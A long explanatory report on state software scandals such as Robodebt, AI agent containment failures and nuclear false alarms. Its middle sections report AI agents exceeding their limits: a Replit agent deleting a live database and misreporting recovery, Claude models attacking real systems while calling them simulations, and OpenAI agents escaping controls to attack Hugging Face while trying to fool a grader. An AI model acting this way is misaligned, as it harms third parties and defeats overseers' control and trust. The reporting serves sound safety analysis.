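People inside the organisations raised the right objections early. In 2014, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which bases entitlement on actual income in each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 that there had been no testing, and anonymous public servants who felt silenced.

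In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a memo that the agency had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

Pressure to please superiors probably played a part in Australia's Robodebt case. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's banking regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers" who wanted savings. But she also found dishonesty and collusion, which are different from bias. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that two of the six people she had referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal,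 and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog. The commission cleared the other four. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

In early 2017, the Ombudsman investigated whether Robodebt was lawful, and the Department of Social Services misled him. It first gave him a new opinion in favour of averaging. It handed over the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it, and gave a false explanation of why that advice no longer applied. His report that April left out the question of legal authority and described the debts as accurate based on the available information. Ministers then cited the report for years as independent proof that the scheme was sound. But his review depended on the department's account, just as reviewers who consult the same outdated record depend on that record.

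### Admitting the fault costs more each year

Suppose a scheme issues 1,000 wrong debts a month and collects an average of A$2,000 on each. If the government admits the error after three months, it owes A$6 million in refunds, compared with A$72 million after three years. Each further month adds A$2 million. The government owes the existing refunds whether or not it continues the scheme, so continuing because of them would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

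An individual official may have different incentives. Admitting the error could end their career, while waiting might leave the problem to a successor. Much of what looks like the sunk-cost fallacy may therefore be self-protection. The inquiries give clearer evidence of organisations persisting than of what their leaders were thinking.

The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. Instead, ministers attacked the scheme's critics, and it continued for almost three more years. In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it. When a recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending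 the case without a ruling. The department gave in only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejected averaging and a second case was about to succeed.

The Post Office also paid heavily for resisting. It settled with the group of postmasters for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports that compensation had reached £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, with 2,434 people still waiting for full redress. That sum covers thousands more people than the settlement, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the cost of delay, but an admission in the early 2000s would have left far fewer people to compensate.

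### How the scandals harmed the state

In the Netherlands, a parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month, when an election was only two months away. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government, so the resignation had limited effect on who held power.

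Australia expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That total includes a further A$475 million settlement, announced in 2025, that still needed court approval. The article also reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides.

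In 2024, Parliament passed a law to quash Horizon convictions in bulk because reviewing them one by one in the courts would have taken too long. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that 111 police investigators are working through eight million documents, and that the team must double in size to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. That would be nearly three decades after the first branches received Horizon.

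### British child benefit payments in 2025

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, more recently repeated several of these mistakes but stopped much sooner. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but some don't report the move. In March 2024, HMRC began a pilot to look for these parents using airline data held by the Home Office. The pilot used data matching rather than machine learning.

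The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC knew the travel records could be misleading, for example by showing a trip that someone had booked but never taken. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records for signs that the person was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone received a letter.

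For the wider launch in August 2025, HMRC used temporary staff instead. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process without formally assessing the risk. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, immediately suspending each person's payments and asking them to prove they lived in the UK. People travelling to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

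Most of those people were entitled to the money. In a letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive reported that about 14,400 people, or 61%, were eligible in some 23,700 closed cases (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 out of 826 were eligible, or 90%. Many people there fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and cross the land border by road, so the airline data showed them leaving but not coming back. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of over 8,000 eligible people who lost payments without warning. That count may leave out people whose payments HMRC restored automatically after a payroll check.

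HMRC reacted much faster than the organisations in the older scandals. Within two to four weeks of problems emerging in October, it stopped opening enquiries, brought back a payroll check, let people confirm their eligibility by telephone and apologised. By the end of December, it had completed 93% of the enquiries into people it found eligible. By April 2026, it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, split among 51 people.

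When HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026, it gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped their payments. It also checked payroll records first, excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and added ferry and train data. Of the roughly 650 new cases closed by late July, almost half involved ineligible people. That share could change, because in the first round it rose from 8% in November to 39% as slower cases closed. Even if half of the new enquiries concern eligible families, each mistake should do less harm, because a family that answers in time keeps its payments.

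The exercise also shows why an organisation can't abandon an investigation whenever people complain. HMRC found about 9,300 people who were not entitled to the benefit and estimates that the exercise saved £60 million. But the weeks of hardship for eligible families were largely avoidable, because the pilot had included the check that would have spared many of them.

### What carries over to AI

Ordinary software caused great harm in Australia and Britain without machine learning, but machine learning could make such scandals harder to end. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, but once lawyers understood the averaging method, they could show on one page why it was wrong. Engineers could trace a false Horizon loss to a bug. A learned model may have no single rule that an accused person can challenge.

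An organisation may then answer a person's complaint by citing the model's overall accuracy. This is a poor defence because, if fraud is rare, most of the people an accurate model flags may still be innocent. An auditor can test a learned model for discrimination by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in nationality and comparing the scores.

### Are these failures of justice or of security?

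The term "security disaster" describes these cases better from the citizens' point of view than from the state's. Citizens' security includes their liberty and livelihood, and many people lost one or both through the actions of their own state. Robodebt's A$2.4 billion (about US$1.6 billion) also exceeds the sum in California's definition of catastrophic risk, though the harm built up over years and no single incident caused it. For the state, there is some reason to call these cases failures of justice instead, because no enemy gained anything and a government's resignation after a critical report may be a sign that democratic control is working.

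The same failure to correct records can occur in systems built for security. In October 2024, the Home Office introduced Helios, an information system for border control. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected errors immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border* reports that with Helios, officers had to rely on the original data's owner to fix mistakes, but had no proper way to report them. The Home Office also told officers to leave personal details out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the incorrect record.

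The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system a year later. By March 2026, officers had used it to report 6,500 incidents, and about 5,000 incorrect records had been removed. Before that, incorrect records had led officers to stop people for additional checks. The UK's data protection regulator noted that none of those people had complained, perhaps because the Home Office had never told them why they were stopped.

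## How set-up mistakes let AI agents damage other organisations

An AI agent can delete files, log in to computers or publish programs itself, whereas a wrong record at the border delays a traveller only if an officer acts on it. If nobody approves the agent's actions beforehand, the harmful ones take effect.

Even a low error rate matters because an agent may take thousands of actions during one task. If each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

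How badly an AI agent can damage other organisations depends largely on how people set it up. Permissions determine which files and accounts it can use, and isolation determines which other computers it can reach. People can also tell the agent what to leave alone, but this works only if it follows the instructions.

### Why the mistakes are easy to make

| Set-up mistake | Why people make it |
|---|---|
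| Leaving a test connected to the internet | Each organisation involved assumes the other has sealed it |
| Giving an agent more access than its task needs | Broad access saves time, while narrow access makes some tasks fail |
| Not saying which systems are off limits | The designer assumes the agent can't reach any others |
| Approving an agent's requests without reading them | Nearly all earlier requests were harmless |
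| Explaining away an alarm | Odd activity is normal in a security test |

In July 2025, too much access let a coding agent from Replit delete a customer's live database. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he could not restore them.

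The agent disobeyed an instruction, but it could delete the data only because its permissions covered the live database as well as a test copy. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate test and live databases. Lemkin recovered his records, so the lasting harm was small.

Many coding agents ask the user before they do something risky, but this human check only works if the user reads the requests. Suppose an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user will see a dangerous request about once every ten working days, so approving a request without reading it will almost always turn out fine. Reviewers of any reliable system learn to skip checks in this way. A user who approves everything misses every dangerous request, just as if the agent had never asked.

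The break-ins of 2026 provide evidence about isolation, permissions and ignored alarms, but not about this habit, because they happened in tests where the agents worked without asking anyone.

### Claude models in an unsealed test

AI developers test whether their models could break into computers, often with a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret text, the flag, from a target machine. Developers turn off some of the model's usual safeguards to measure its full ability. They therefore rely on a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from everything else.

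Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during such exercises. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the exercises covered.

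| Claude model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it |
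| An internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts | Concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, so some confusion was understandable. Mythos 5's confusion was harder to justify, because it took steps that should not have been necessary in a sealed exercise. It needed an email address to publish its package, and first tried to get one by using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number.

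Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation explained its behaviour. It restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single results from the run without the earlier context.

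These results suggest that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which resembles confirmation bias. They also led Anthropic to change its account. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developer intended, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements.

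McKerchar notes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic reviewed its past runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It missed the January case involving Opus 4.6, which staff found in August while collecting records for outside investigators. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

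The three incidents in the first search involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 searched. A check of 1,000 similar runs before a model's release would have had only about a 4% chance of finding even one break-in. The search covered every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, so the rate among runs that did reach it must be higher.

### One testing company and four developers

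Meta, Google and OpenAI have confirmed similar break-ins during tests run with Irregular. Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, entered an outside service through a security flaw. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of this from Irregular, which blamed the same fault that had affected Anthropic's tests. Meta has not named the service or described the damage. It has also published nothing about the model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model ignored signs that the service was real.

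Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that OpenAI's models exploited a basic weakness in a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. A person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that this happened in the same Irregular evaluation.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two. Google said that Gemini stopped each time once it identified the company as real, that the companies suffered no harm, and that the behaviour was not misalignment. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, about two months after the break-ins.

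Google's denial of misalignment is reasonable if misalignment means continuing after recognising that a target is real. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered protected systems, and a more careful model might have checked whether the target was real before guessing a password.

The developers mostly blamed Irregular. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the Gemini incidents to a misconfiguration by the testing partner, and Meta used the same word. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, which implies that both were at fault. TechSpot reports that Anthropic also admitted a "failure of operational security" and said its models were not "perfectly aligned".

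Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available". The company stressed that Meta's case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack, as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also reports. That defends Irregular against the charge that a model defeated its security, but it makes the human mistake look simpler, because the model already had internet access and didn't need to escape.

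The developers could have checked the connection themselves before running models without safeguards. Each seems to have trusted a specialist to do it, much as planners at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old records. Because they all used the same specialist, one fault could affect several competing companies at once, which made it a common-cause failure.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

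The most serious of these break-ins began in a test that did have barriers. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that many agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use did not allow the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

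OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But the agents could all install programs from the same internal software store, and one with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store this way, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Some got around OpenAI's network controls by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the store, then found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online.

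The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. They did not submit the flags, because a published paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that a grader would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool this grader. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

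The agents had been instructed to use only the intended flaw, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack still joined in, and about 700 took part overall. Many wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and it believes this training carried over to the improvised board.

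Training may also explain the agents' persistence. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to keep working on hard problems. When OpenAI reviewed that training, it found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for succeeding by forbidden means, such as giving itself extra access to a computer. This kind of probing became more common as training continued.

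The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process data for Hugging Face's users. They also downloaded four private collections of code, took credentials and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. They got from a single worker to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found that they reached only limited internal data, and a change they proposed to Hugging Face's code never went into use.

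The attack slowed on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, suddenly stopped running. The investigators think an unrelated process probably shut them down. Without this lucky interruption, the attack might have done more damage before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The alarms before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Further warnings followed:

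| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced this to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the software store, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, repaired known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
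| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The staff who responded in June correctly identified the source of the alarm, but they mistakenly let the test continue because they knew the source. Cybersecurity tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity, which made this an easy mistake and meant that the usual signs of an attack no longer prompted anyone to stop one.

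After the outage in July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had used but not the conditions that had led them to look for weaknesses. The new run still had a persistent model, impossible tasks and a shared store. The leaders handling incidents did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance, although responders had linked the June alarm to it. As with the analyst's note about the school in Minab, information held within the organisation apparently did not reach the people making the decision.

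Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents only on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials.

The outside inquiry has weaknesses. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. Its scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse more than 1,000 very long records. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule this out.

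### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also quotes OpenAI calling the attack a "warning shot" for the world.

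California's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, which in California law is harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The complaint says that in one case OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, though not all of the incidents were attacks on outsiders.

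OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The other developers' incidents support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they do not rebut the charge that OpenAI missed its own warnings. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

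"Entirely foreseeable" is still a strong claim. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the particular flaw its agents used in July, because nobody knew about it beforehand. But by 5 July, it knew that agents in this test had taken over the software store, so it had good reason to expect another attempt. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000 in penalties, so the orders would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. Other states are also pressing OpenAI for answers. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, describes a coalition of 15 states, though it wrongly says that OpenAI had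 released the experimental model.

### Old errors or a new cause?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the Hugging Face attack had more to do with poor containment than with a new kind of attacker. On this view, the incidents involve old configuration errors and a faster actor, and the outcome still depends on the basic practices that security teams have relied on for three decades. Sophos sells security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but much of the evidence supports it.

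An open connection, a shared credential and an ignored alarm could all have contributed to a break-in 20 years ago. In the incidents Anthropic first disclosed, its models mostly used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords, which would also have worked for a human intruder. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

The best evidence for a new cause comes from a test with no set-up mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on real systems. Anthropic's experiments with edited evidence also point to a new cause, because Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that its target was real grew clearer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*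 (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

A model's biased reasoning can also disable a safeguard. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated this as true. AI code auditors make the same kind of mistake when they accept a false assurance from another tool. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

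Differences between models are harder to interpret. Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped when they recognised real companies, while Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that its target was real. This suggests that the same open connection can be much more dangerous with one model than with another. But when Anthropic restarted its research model from earlier points in the run, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Google has not published a similar test of Gemini.

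Neither reading means that ordinary users face the same risk. The models ran without their normal safeguards and had been told to break into something. OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in its products could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym over 100 times less likely. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the Replit case shows that an agent with too much access can do damage without attacking anyone.

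Most of the incidents needed both a human mistake and a failing in the model. If isolation failed in 1% of tests and the model attacked real systems in 80% of those, there would be 8 attacks per 1,000 tests. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions at about that 80% rate in Anthropic's simulated replication. A model with a 30% rate, like Anthropic's newer models in the same simulation, would reduce the number of attacks to 3. Keeping the old model but cutting isolation failures to 0.1% would reduce it to 0.8.

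This arithmetic favours better isolation, but it assumes that the model does not affect how often isolation fails. That was roughly true of Irregular's tests, where people had left the connection open before the models started. At OpenAI, however, the agents searched for weaknesses and escaped on their own. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. A small set-up mistake is therefore more dangerous with a persistent agent, because the agent may look for it as a human adversary would.

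## How a false warning could lead states to war

After the attack on Hugging Face became public, it took four days to establish that OpenAI's agents were behind it. A president who hears that nuclear missiles are approaching may have only a few minutes to decide whether the report is true and whether to fire back, and a wrong decision could kill more people than any other error in the chain.

No state has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, so the evidence about this danger comes from near misses, calculations and simulations. Even a small risk matters. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of one each year amounts to an average of 1,000 deaths a year.

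### From the sensor to the president

The US system of the late Cold War is the best documented. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground radars later detected the missile itself. The data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Its computers automatically sent warnings to other command centres, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers then discussed the warning in telephone conferences at rising levels of urgency. The president and the defence secretary joined only at the highest level, the Missile Attack Conference.

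Most of the times below come from *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) by the National Security Archive, a US institute that publishes declassified documents.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch from Soviet territory | 25 to 30 minutes before impact |
| Radars detect long-range missiles | about 15 minutes before impact |
| Radars detect missiles from a submarine off the American coast | 3 to 7 minutes before impact |
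| Officers assess the warning | less than 6 minutes in 1979, by the Pentagon's account |
| The president decides whether to retaliate | 3 to 7 minutes |

With 25 minutes of warning, a 6-minute assessment and a 7-minute decision would leave 12 minutes to reach the president, send orders and launch missiles. If officers waited for radar to confirm what the satellites had detected, they would have only 15 minutes for all of these steps. If the missiles came from a submarine, the president's decision alone could take longer than their flight. Some states may have even less time today. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report, quotes the political scientist Nathan Orlando's estimate that hypersonic missiles and radar evasion could cut the time for a decision to three minutes.

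Early-warning systems are already partly automated, but people still interpret what the sensors detect. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several plans to give AI a larger role. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants AI to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

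Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is putting planning, intelligence analysis and office work ahead of nuclear operations in its use of AI. But nuclear systems are becoming less separate from the Pentagon's other systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon intends to connect nuclear command to a joint network in which AI helps to organise and analyse incoming information.

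Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, thinks the greatest danger may come from AI that has no authority over a weapon. In his *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), he argues that such AI could still shape what commanders believe and speed up their decisions.

### The alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a simulation and had somehow reached the live warning display. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

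Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies, because they received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but neither the satellites nor the radars, which were working normally, had detected any. By Brown's account, officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes and never convened the conference that would have included Carter.

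Other accounts are more alarming than Brown's. He wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US group that campaigns on nuclear weapons, says that missile crews did and that bomber crews boarded their planes. According to documents the National Security Archive published later, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, with 1,400 missiles on the screens. Brown was trying to reassure the president, so his version should be read with some caution. But he and the Union of Concerned Scientists agree that sensors unaffected by the error revealed it.

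Brown told Carter that the error could not happen again, because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The rule addressed only one way a false warning could arise. Four months later, during a test at a radar that was not yet in service, the system registered a simulated target as real. NORAD convened a conference a minute later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events*.

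In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages with 2s, so the messages reported 2 and later 200 approaching missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers found that the sensors had detected nothing. Kimball (2019) links this alarm to a 3 a.m. call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 2,200 missiles, although the National Security Archive earlier dated the call to November 1979. Brzezinski was about to call the president when his assistant called back to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

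### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when its computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people. Petrov's orders were to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but he decided it was false.

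According to RFE/RL, he made this decision because an American first strike with only five missiles seemed odd, he did not fully trust the newly installed system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He was right, because a satellite had registered reflected sunlight as missile exhaust. But the National Security Archive recounts that he could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed.

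Petrov often gets credit for preventing a nuclear war. His judgement clearly reduced the danger, but nobody can know whether a more obedient officer would have started one. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might well have reacted badly, but they too would have had time to learn that the radars showed nothing. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) says that the computer had already alerted the general staff automatically. If so, other officers had the warning and did not act on it.

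Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was that it showed too few missiles for a real attack. That reasoning would not have helped the Americans in 1979, when the false display showed an attack of the size they expected. It could also have misled Petrov if the United States had really fired a few missiles to kill the Soviet leadership. The radar check was more dependable because it worked for both small and large attacks.

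### How a crisis changes the meaning of an alarm

Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, a false alarm occurs on one day in 10,000, and the system detects 99% of real attacks. By Bayes' rule, which applies to security alerts in the same way, an alarm is real only about 1% of the time. The confidence level a system reports is no substitute for this calculation. In October 1960, a radar station in Greenland mistook echoes from the rising moon for a Soviet attack, which it reported with 99.9% certainty, according to RTVI.

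The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. The table's last column assumes that radars would detect 99% of real attacks, have had time to do so, and don't share the satellites' faults.

| Chance of an attack that day | After the alarm | After radars then detect nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
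| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |

Raising the starting odds of an attack during a crisis is reasonable, because states are more likely to attack then. Low odds were also reasonable during the false alarm of 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that tensions were low, so there was some scepticism about the warning from the beginning. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alarm could have ended worse if it had come during a serious dispute with Moscow or a Soviet missile test.

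Leaders may misjudge how dangerous a crisis is. If they have convinced themselves that there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack today, an alarm will seem conclusive, and they will remain half convinced even if radar detects nothing. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes expected an attack and interpreted an airliner's movements as one.

False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when both sides move more forces and hold more exercises. If false alarms occurred on one day in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the 91% in the table would fall to 50%. An officer who still relied on the peacetime rate would trust the alarm far too much.

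### How escalation builds

A false warning can be dangerous even if nobody launches a missile in response. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, for example because a machine malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but doesn't know that the act crosses a rival's red line. For example, an air force might destroy an enemy radar to protect its bombers without knowing that the enemy also uses the radar for nuclear warning.

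Escalation may begin with a misread signal. AI agents could create a new kind of misread signal, because a state whose military computers are attacked by one may not know whether a rival ordered the attack. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from experts in both countries that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A leader who already expected war would be more likely to assume the other side had attacked.

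Waiting for certainty that an attack is real is harder for a state that fears losing its land-based missiles, which sit in silos whose locations the enemy knows. By 1979, US war plans included an option called launch under attack, firing these missiles before the incoming ones landed. William Odom, a White House military aide, objected that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify this and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos", according to the National Security Archive (2019).

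AI could increase that fear by making hidden weapons easier to find. Horowitz and colleagues explain that machine learning might help a state locate mobile missiles and submarines, though striking them all in time would remain difficult. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes US interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a launch and disable the missile beforehand. Such a system could be destabilising even if it worked badly, because a rival that believed it worked would have a reason to fire early.

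A frightened state may also automate its response. Horowitz and colleagues expect that states least sure they could retaliate after a first strike will accept the riskiest automation. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, which allowed a few officers in a bunker to order a launch if they had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons had exploded. The system may have given leaders less reason to rush, since they could be more confident of retaliation, but it left the final human check to very few people.

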